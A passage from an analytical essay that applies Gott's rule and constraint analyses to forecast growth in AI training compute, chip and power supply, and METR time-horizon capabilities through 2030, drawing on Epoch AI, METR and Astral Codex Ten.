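Another danger is counting one limit several times. Suppose the 0.7 comes from multiplying three chances of 0.89, one each for avoiding a shortage of money, electricity and factory space. If the other two shortages would happen only because money ran short, there is only one limit. The chance of avoiding it is 0.89, and the combined forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.57.

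Gott's rule may also include limits already. It doesn't distinguish between the reasons trends end, and all six of the named technology trends broke at a limit of one of the four kinds. If so, multiplying by 0.7 counts the same risk twice. If half of the hazard in Gott's rule comes from limits that forecasters can list in advance, the factor from the rule should be the square root of 7/11, or 0.80. The combined chance is then 0.56 instead of 0.45.

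With a record of past cases, the correction is simpler. A past trend that ended at a limit forecasters had already identified should be treated as still running when it reached that limit, so its years count but its end does not count as a break. In the earlier invented example, five trends lasted 100 years in total, and a seven-year-old trend had an 83% chance of lasting four more years. If two of the five ended at limits known in advance, only three breaks remain, and the chance that no other cause ends the trend in those four years is (107/111)³, or 90%. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 63%. Keeping the two endings as breaks would count the limits twice and give 58%.

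## AI computing power through 2030

Developers train AI models in data centres, often on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in one training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes records of training compute and several related quantities, which have been growing at different rates and for different lengths of time.

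According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (those among the five largest models) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations from satellite images and permits. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, reports four- to fivefold annual growth in the training compute of notable models since 2010.

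Gott's rule gives each trend a different chance of lasting four more years, to the end of 2030:

| What grows | Growth per year | Start | Age (years) | Chance of lasting through 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, notable models | 4 to 5 times | 2010 | 17 | 0.81 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 times | 2020 | 7 | 0.64 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 2024 | 3 | 0.43 |
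| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | August 2024 | 2.3 | 0.37 |

The first two rows describe nearly the same trend. The 90% confidence interval for growth since 2020 is four- to sixfold, which overlaps with the estimate for the period since 2010. The chance rises from 0.64 to 0.81 mainly because the higher figure counts from the start of the deep learning era. A forecaster can defend either number, but the choice of start date adds no information about the future.

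The chip trend is younger because it began when growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold. The training trend doesn't show that break, but training runs need chips, so a forecaster who relies on the training trend also relies on the younger chip trend. Chip sales show some signs of having slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds these signs statistically insignificant, and they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

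### The largest known training run

The fivefold trend could already have broken without outsiders noticing. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

Larger training runs may well have taken place. The same list names a record data centre that others had overtaken by mid-2026, so its training record may be out of date too. Developers of closed models have also published little about their training compute since early 2025. But companies also had a reason to hold back from larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they put a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training recipe before paying for a long run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier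 model, yet it didn't seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

A pause of a year or two wouldn't count as a break in the trend if larger training runs then caught up with the old trend line. Still, the situation resembles Koomey's law, where more than half a century of steady growth obscured a break that had happened a decade earlier.

### The compute trend of 2018

Forecasters have had one earlier chance to predict the end of a compute trend. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (a factor of 11.5 a year), growing more than 300,000-fold. The trend was six years old, so Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of ending between 2020 and 2036.

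Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used the rival method. He argued that such fast growth would eventually make training runs unaffordable. He estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, to between 2022 and 2028, depending on how much developers could spend and how quickly computing got cheaper. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, also judged the trend unsustainable, calculating that if it continued, the largest run would cost more than the annual US GDP by about 2026.

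By 2022 the trend was long over. AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, used roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about 3 × 10²³. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵, or 100 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but the 2018 trend implied more than 100,000 times as much. A later fit to a larger set of models gave a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, close to today's estimates.

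The trend ended well before reaching Carey's upper limit, probably for reasons other than cost. Even in 2025, the compute for training one leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of US output. A limit of this kind gives only the longest time a trend can last.

Some of the break may also be an artefact of the data. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, the chart showed selected, well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time". A line fitted to a few exceptional runs will be too steep if the last one is unusually large.

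If the trend ended before 2020, Gott's 50% interval missed as well, because the trend broke too early, as it did with disk density and Koomey's law. Training compute kept growing by a factor of four or five a year, so a 2018 prediction of continued exponential growth would have been right, but one that assumed the published rate would have been off by a factor of more than a thousand within five years.

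### Four constraints on a run in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030. It first extrapolated the trend. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated at the time that this figure was growing fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would give 5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

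Epoch AI then estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. The last column below converts these limits into dates, by extending fourfold growth from 2024:

| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | When fourfold growth gets there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028 to 2032 |
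| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2029 to 2032 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2029 to 2035 |
| Latency | Minimum delays in current hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2032 to 2034 |

The dates are rough because each limit was calculated for 2030 and most of the limits change over time. But growth is so fast that even the hundredfold range in the estimate for power corresponds to only 3.3 years.

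**Power.** Epoch AI estimated power needs by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

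Epoch AI expected the capacity of all US data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one run. These central estimates left room for the on-trend run, but with only a third more power than it would need. If compute grows fourfold a year, that margin covers less than three months of growth.

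No single site was likely to supply 8 gigawatts, so the run would have to be spread over several. Distance is not a serious obstacle, because chips need to share their results only once per batch of training data. Each exchange requires two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, which a signal can make in 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run allows 240 million such exchanges, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

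The on-trend run needs chips with the combined computing power of almost 20 million H100s. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must equal about 100 million H100s. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, there would be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several times the on-trend size. It expected the main bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor.

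**Data.** Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Under a widely used scaling rule known as Chinchilla, the most efficient model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. With D tokens, the compute is therefore

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Compute rises with the square of the data, so fourfold annual growth in compute requires data only to double each year. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the on-trend run would need about 820 trillion. Epoch AI thought that images and video could supply the rest, but it was unsure how many tokens' worth of information they contain, so its range for data is the widest of the four. It left out synthetic data, which AI models generate for training. Such data could raise the limit a great deal but would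 require some extra compute.

A model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch must pass through every layer in turn. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so at some size the unavoidable delays, called latency, would make training take longer than is practical. Bigger batches help only up to a point. Latency is the most distant of the limits on training, and connecting the chips differently could move it further away.

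Considering the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible, the same figure the trend implied. Power was likely to be the first limit reached, and chips the second. Epoch AI modeled some dependence between the constraints, because a boom that pays for chip factories would probably pay for power stations too.

The analysis doesn't give a probability that the trend will continue. It covers technical factors and resources, but mostly leaves out whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the necessary chips. Some of its assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as limiting the power supply to what utilities and analysts already forecast.

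### Arguments for a slowdown

*AI in 2030*, published a year later, reaches a similar conclusion. It projects that growth of four- to fivefold a year will continue, bringing the largest runs to about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and finds no single compelling reason for the trend to stop. But it estimates that such a run would need about 10 gigawatts, more than three times as much power per operation as in the earlier analysis, which estimated 6 gigawatts for a run twice as large. The gap is about the size of the threefold increase in training time that the earlier analysis assumed, and *AI in 2030* suggests that training times may stop growing.

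Longer training runs have been an easy source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Beyond about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4) instead of fivefold, or about 160-fold over four years instead of 625-fold.

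The slowdown in training time may have come early. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If so, developers stopped lengthening runs before exhausting this source of growth, and could still gain a factor of about four by going back to longer runs.

Longer construction times may also slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI researchers estimate that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but that a new data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. By their estimate, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing what it earns, so investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step have to wait longer each time. If the trend at the time had continued, a single company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of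 compute in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

This argument is plausible, but the slowdown hasn't appeared yet. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, as the researchers estimated, but the largest companies have been willing to start the next one before the last has paid off. The researchers also said that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies used a larger share of their chips for training.

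*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a clearer slowdown. In its forecast, the leading model of 2031 uses only 11 times as much compute in pretraining, the first stage of training, as the leading model of 2028, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. It also predicts that the shortage of training data will worsen over those years, from a factor of 4 to a factor of 15.

### The 2024 assumptions two years later

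Most of what Epoch AI assumed about supply in 2024 now looks too low:

| | Expected in 2024 | Situation in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | About 1.1 gigawatts by spring |
| Power for the best-supplied company | About 10 gigawatts by 2030 | OpenAI had 1.9 at the end of 2025 and forecast more than 10 in 2027 |
| Growth in computing power of new chips | 1.9 to 2.9 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
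| World stock of chips | About 100 million H100-equivalents needed by 2030 | About 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |
| Spending | Reported plans for one $100 billion project by 2028 | Nearly $1 trillion a year across the industry |

Power has grown much faster than expected. The central estimate in 2024 was that US capacity for AI would grow by 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which implies about 9.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts worldwide use in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's, and US companies own most of the chips. It also reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If OpenAI meets its own forecast, it alone will have the power that Epoch AI expected for 2030 about three years early.

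The forecast for chips was more accurate. Epoch AI predicted that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and assumed that each chip would improve 44% a year, which together imply that new computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The actual factor is 2.5. Epoch AI also identified the right bottlenecks, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which its *Data Insights* lists as the limits on output in 2025. If the stock of chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will pass 100 million H100-equivalents in late 2027.

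Plans for single sites give less support to the trend continuing. The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the record doubled every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. The largest known site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 11 months. Large sites take around two years to build, so work on any site that could rival Hyperion by then has probably begun. But plans do change. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach only 1.1 million the following month.

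The 2024 analysis examined money less than any other constraint, though it considered investment of trillions of dollars plausible if AI could replace human labour. Spending has since risen quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has signed multi-gigawatt agreements with Amazon and Google, and agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power. Investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026.

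The companies that own most of the data centres can no longer pay for all this from their earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year or so, but borrowing makes the trend depend on lenders' confidence, which can change much faster than the supply of power or chips.

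### How much of the world's capacity one run would need

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which is possible only because each run uses a small part of the total. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. Runs could therefore grow 40-fold relative to capacity before one needed every AI chip in the world.

In the report, training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold. By the formula for a moving limit, runs would use all the capacity in ln(40)/ln(4/2.3), or 6.7 years, at fourfold growth and in 4.8 years at fivefold growth, which is between about 2030 and 2032.

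No company will get all the chips, so the practical limit comes sooner. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumed that the largest run could use about 26% of capacity. The table gives the share that a single run would need at the end of 2030, five years on from the 2.5%:

| Growth of training runs | Capacity grows 2.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold a year | 40% | 26% | 11% |
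| 5-fold a year | 121% | 80% | 32% |

The stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. The middle column is therefore the most natural guess. In that column, fourfold growth only just fits under the 26% limit, and fivefold growth would need four-fifths of the world's AI chips for a single run.

Longer training runs could reduce the number of chips needed, since each chip would do more work. Extending a run from two months to nine would cut the required share of the world's capacity from 80% to about 18%. Fivefold growth through 2030 is therefore possible, but only if chip sales keep up their present pace, developers accept runs of nearly the maximum useful length, and one company commits close to a fifth of the world's capacity to a single model. If a forecaster gives all this an even chance, multiplying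 that by the 0.64 from Gott's rule gives a probability of about one in three. Fourfold growth is much easier to sustain, and many people would say that the trend had continued.

The same constraint applies to a company's other uses of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five years.

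Once the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, annual spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, even as computing gets cheaper. Spending is already approaching 1% of gross world product, so two doublings would take it to nearly 4%. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

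Computing capacity would still grow quickly after such a break. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stopped rising, computing power per dollar might still improve by 49% a year, as it has since 2023. In that case, if companies kept their old chips running, the world's computing capacity would grow by about 90% in the first year and 70% in the second.

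## AI capability trends through 2030

Ability doesn't increase at a fixed rate with training compute, so a forecast of compute isn't enough to predict what models will be able to do in 2030. To predict that, many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

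### A trend that sped up

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance is one-half when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months and reached about an hour.

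In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Starting from there, the old and new rates give very different results for late 2030:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in late 2030 (working years of 2,000 hours) |
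| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1.6 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 140 |

Anyone who predicts that "the trend will continue" therefore has to name a rate. The seven-month trend has broken, even though progress got faster.

METR's six-year trend had probably ended before METR published it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI tested four capability measures for a break and found that the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One measure showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, six months before METR's paper. Gott's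 rule would have given the trend a 50% chance of breaking between 2027 and 2043, but it broke before that range, as the trends in disk density and computing efficiency broke before theirs.

The faster trend may be due largely to a single change in method. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The frontier's growth rate on this index roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. If both companies got the same one-time boost from training models to reason, the frontier's growth isn't repeatedly accelerating.

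The faster trend is just over two years old if dated from September 2024, and Gott's rule gives it a 36% chance of lasting four more years. The looser trend of rapid exponential growth, dated from 2019, has a 66% chance of lasting that long.

### Seven more years

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to AI in his May 2026 essay "The Sigmoids Won't Save You". He was answering people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. He agrees that they do, but points out that this doesn't tell anyone when. If nobody understands the process, he recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long again. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he expects another seven years "on average", with a 22% chance of less than two. The calculation is

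P(ends within 2 years) = 1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%

This is Gott's rule, a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1. The mean of that distribution is infinite, so the seven years must be the median, as Alexander calls it elsewhere in the essay. If seven years were the mean, alpha would be 2 and the trend's chance of ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Its chance of lasting from May 2026 to the end of 2030 would fall from 60% to 36%.

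Alexander, like Monton and Kierland, supports the rule with the example of a passer-by at a geyser. An eruption within the hour would be an extraordinary coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but seems likely if it was ten minutes ago. Caves's objection applies here too, since the passer-by knows how long ago the last eruption was. But Alexander limits the rule to "conditions of true ignorance", and Caves also accepts it under those conditions.

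One objection is that exponential growth, unlike a wall, doesn't continue by default. Alexander partly avoids this problem by applying the rule to the trend's shape, so that the median wait until the shape changes equals the time since it last changed. This definition is clear, but it undermines his figure of seven years. If the last change came with reasoning models in September 2024, the trend was 20 months old when he wrote, so the median wait would also be 20 months. The chance of another change within two years would be 55%, although that change could be a further acceleration. His seven-year figure fits only the looser claim that AI will keep improving dramatically at some unspecified rate.

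Another objection, which Alexander accepts, is that people do know something about the process. He says forecasters understand data centres and their costs, are unsure how long researchers can keep finding ways around data shortages, and have little idea why scaling works at all. According to him, forecasters who model the details expect the current pace to be sustainable for another few years, and he offers the rule to readers who don't trust them. He asks anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level to explain what their model assumes about data centres and algorithms and where it differs from published models or, if they have no model, why they expect the trend to end sooner than the rule implies.

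This is a good reply to someone whose whole argument is that exponentials end. It works less well against a forecaster who knows that five more years of fivefold growth in training runs could require most of the world's AI chips, because the rule assumes ignorance. The challenge also applies to people who are confident that the trend will continue, since the rule leaves a 40% chance that it ends before 2031.

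Another problem is that people started arguing about the time-horizon chart because it showed several years of fast growth. If the trend is dated from when METR published the chart, it had lasted only 14 months by May 2026, and the median forecast is 14 more. Alexander's essay doesn't address this objection. The objection is weaker for someone who had followed language models since 2019, because they would have seen the trend whether or not it became famous.

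### The wait for a new paradigm

Alexander also uses the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to estimate how long the next major AI breakthrough will take. Some sceptics think human-level AI must be far off because it needs a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Nine years have passed since 2017, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance that the wait is three years or less. For a breakthrough as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it is about five years or less. He argues that even the sceptics should therefore take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by the early 2030s.

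The calculation uses only the time since the last breakthrough, although Alexander lists earlier ones. In the 59 years since the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, his list has two breakthroughs at least as important as the transformer, namely deep learning and the transformer itself. The formula for adding past cases then gives a chance of 1 − (59/62)², or 9%, of another within three years, and 25% within nine. These figures are probably too low, because they treat the small field of the 1970s as equal to today's. Alexander says that growing numbers of researchers usually offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He expects the next wait to be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and, he thinks, will grow even faster once AI can contribute to the research.

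He also thinks a new paradigm might not interrupt the trend. Companies have little reason to risk switching to one while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalled, they would try the available alternatives and continue from the same point at the same rate. Chips progressed in much this way, with each technology taking over from the last. But if companies adopt new paradigms only when they have to, nine years without one mostly shows that they haven't had to, and is poor evidence about how long it would take to find a replacement.

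### The S-curve of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is Alexander's main example of a mistaken S-curve. The paper fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest in minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3 had scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 109 in July, so the fit implied a ceiling of a little over three hours.

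They also proposed a two-part model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability that a model gets from its basic training:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. Base ability and reasoning follow separate S-curves, and reasoning is zero for models that lack it. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to do so on 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon would then level off.

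Ge and colleagues proved that the product of any number of S-curves grows roughly exponentially at first, more slowly as each component flattens, and hardly at all after the last one does. The growth rate can only fall in this simplified version, so it can't explain the acceleration of 2024. The fitted model can explain that acceleration because reasoning switches on partway through.

They compared the models by their squared errors. The square roots in the last column give a typical error in minutes:

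| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

This ranking is weak evidence about the future, as Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge. They measured every error on the data used for fitting, and their two-part models have more parameters than METR's exponential. The curves were also fitted differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the measured horizon counts equally for every model. The single S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to recent models. Predicting half of GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes adds 7 to the total squared error, while predicting half of the latest model's 173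 minutes adds about 7,500.

Ge and colleagues say that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a plateau, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, without offering a rigorous one of their own. Alexander overlooks this in his mockery, but he is right about what happened next.

Less than two weeks before the paper appeared, METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next version, Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's revised tasks had raised some scores, including GPT-5's by 55%, but raising the S-curve's ceiling by 55% would bring it only to about five hours, just below the low end of Opus 4.6's interval.

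The two-part model's forecast was also too low. Until July 2026 it stayed close to METR's old exponential, which doubles every seven months. Growth at that rate from 173 minutes would have reached only about six hours by then, so the old exponential was too low as well, as were both S-curves.

Even experts who expected fast growth had trouble predicting these scores. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result she thought this much too conservative. But in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on its new tasks, which is close to her original forecast.

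### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The S-curve fit ran into a problem that affects all early data. A logistic curve with ceiling L, initial growth rate k and midpoint m is

x(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Long before its midpoint m, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is almost exactly the exponential L × e^(−km) × e^(kt). Data from that stage can be used to estimate k and the product L × e^(−km), but not L and m separately. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early curve looks the same.

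The curve drops below the exponential by a fraction exactly equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below:

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Months to midpoint (3.6-month doubling) | Months to midpoint (7-month doubling) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 24 | 46 |
| 10% | 10% | 11 | 22 |
| 25% | 25% | 6 | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

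The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the lower end. A single score that noisy can't reveal a shortfall of 10% or 25% from the exponential trend, and only a few leading models appear each year. At the recent pace, forecasters might not recognise an S-curve until it was within months of its midpoint. For the same reason, years of exponential growth show only that the ceiling is not already close, not whether it is ten or a million times higher.

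A program that fits an S-curve to AI time horizons will still return a ceiling. Plotted in minutes, horizons rose in nearly a straight line from late 2024 to late 2025. An S-curve is nearly straight only around its midpoint, so the program placed the midpoint in that period. Ceilings fitted to Wagenvoort's 120 technology histories also tended to be too low.

### From compute to capability

A model of what drives progress can predict a slowdown before it appears in the scores. The simplest one ties the time horizon to training compute. Suppose that the horizon grows as compute raised to some power. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The older, 3.3-fold growth in horizons then implies a power of 0.74, and the recent tenfold growth implies 1.44. The table starts from 27 hours and gives the horizon in late 2030 if compute keeps growing at its present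 rate, or slows to 2.2-fold a year, the rate in one forecast for the leading models of 2028 to 2031:

| Growth in compute | Older relation (power 0.74) | Recent relation (power 1.44) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold a year | 1.6 working years | 140 working years |
| 2.2-fold a year | 7 working weeks | 1¼ working years |

The compute slowdown cuts the final horizon by a factor of about 11 in one column and 110 in the other, but the choice of column matters just as much.

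This relation counts gains from everything that improved alongside compute, including algorithms, as gains from compute. That may be partly fair, since researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But horizons began growing faster in 2024 even though compute growth didn't speed up. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, probably explains much of the difference. While it was a small part of training, developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. Once it uses a large share of that compute, it can't grow faster than the total for long, so the recent relation may be temporary.

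AI's own contribution to research could instead speed up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. He reckons that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims that compute must be a bottleneck, though he thinks it could become one later. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa describes an eight-parameter model that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. If the loop strengthened before then, even the fast column could underestimate progress.

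### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after the change than in the nearly four years before. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining methods could come as early as 2027.

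The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, the research and unused computing power from those years took effect together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period, roughly 0.045 a year, is a better guide to the future than either line. It is about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

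Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that a change in how models divide text into tokens might also have affected the scores.

The capability trend can continue even if the loss trend really breaks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't depend on the training that comes later.

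The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when loss departed from its trend but broad capability indices didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the gap arose because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Gott's rule gives the ten-month-old loss trend a 17% chance of lasting four more years. Knowing whether OpenAI was catching up would improve that forecast far more than seeing the trend last a few more months.

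### How far to trust the time horizon

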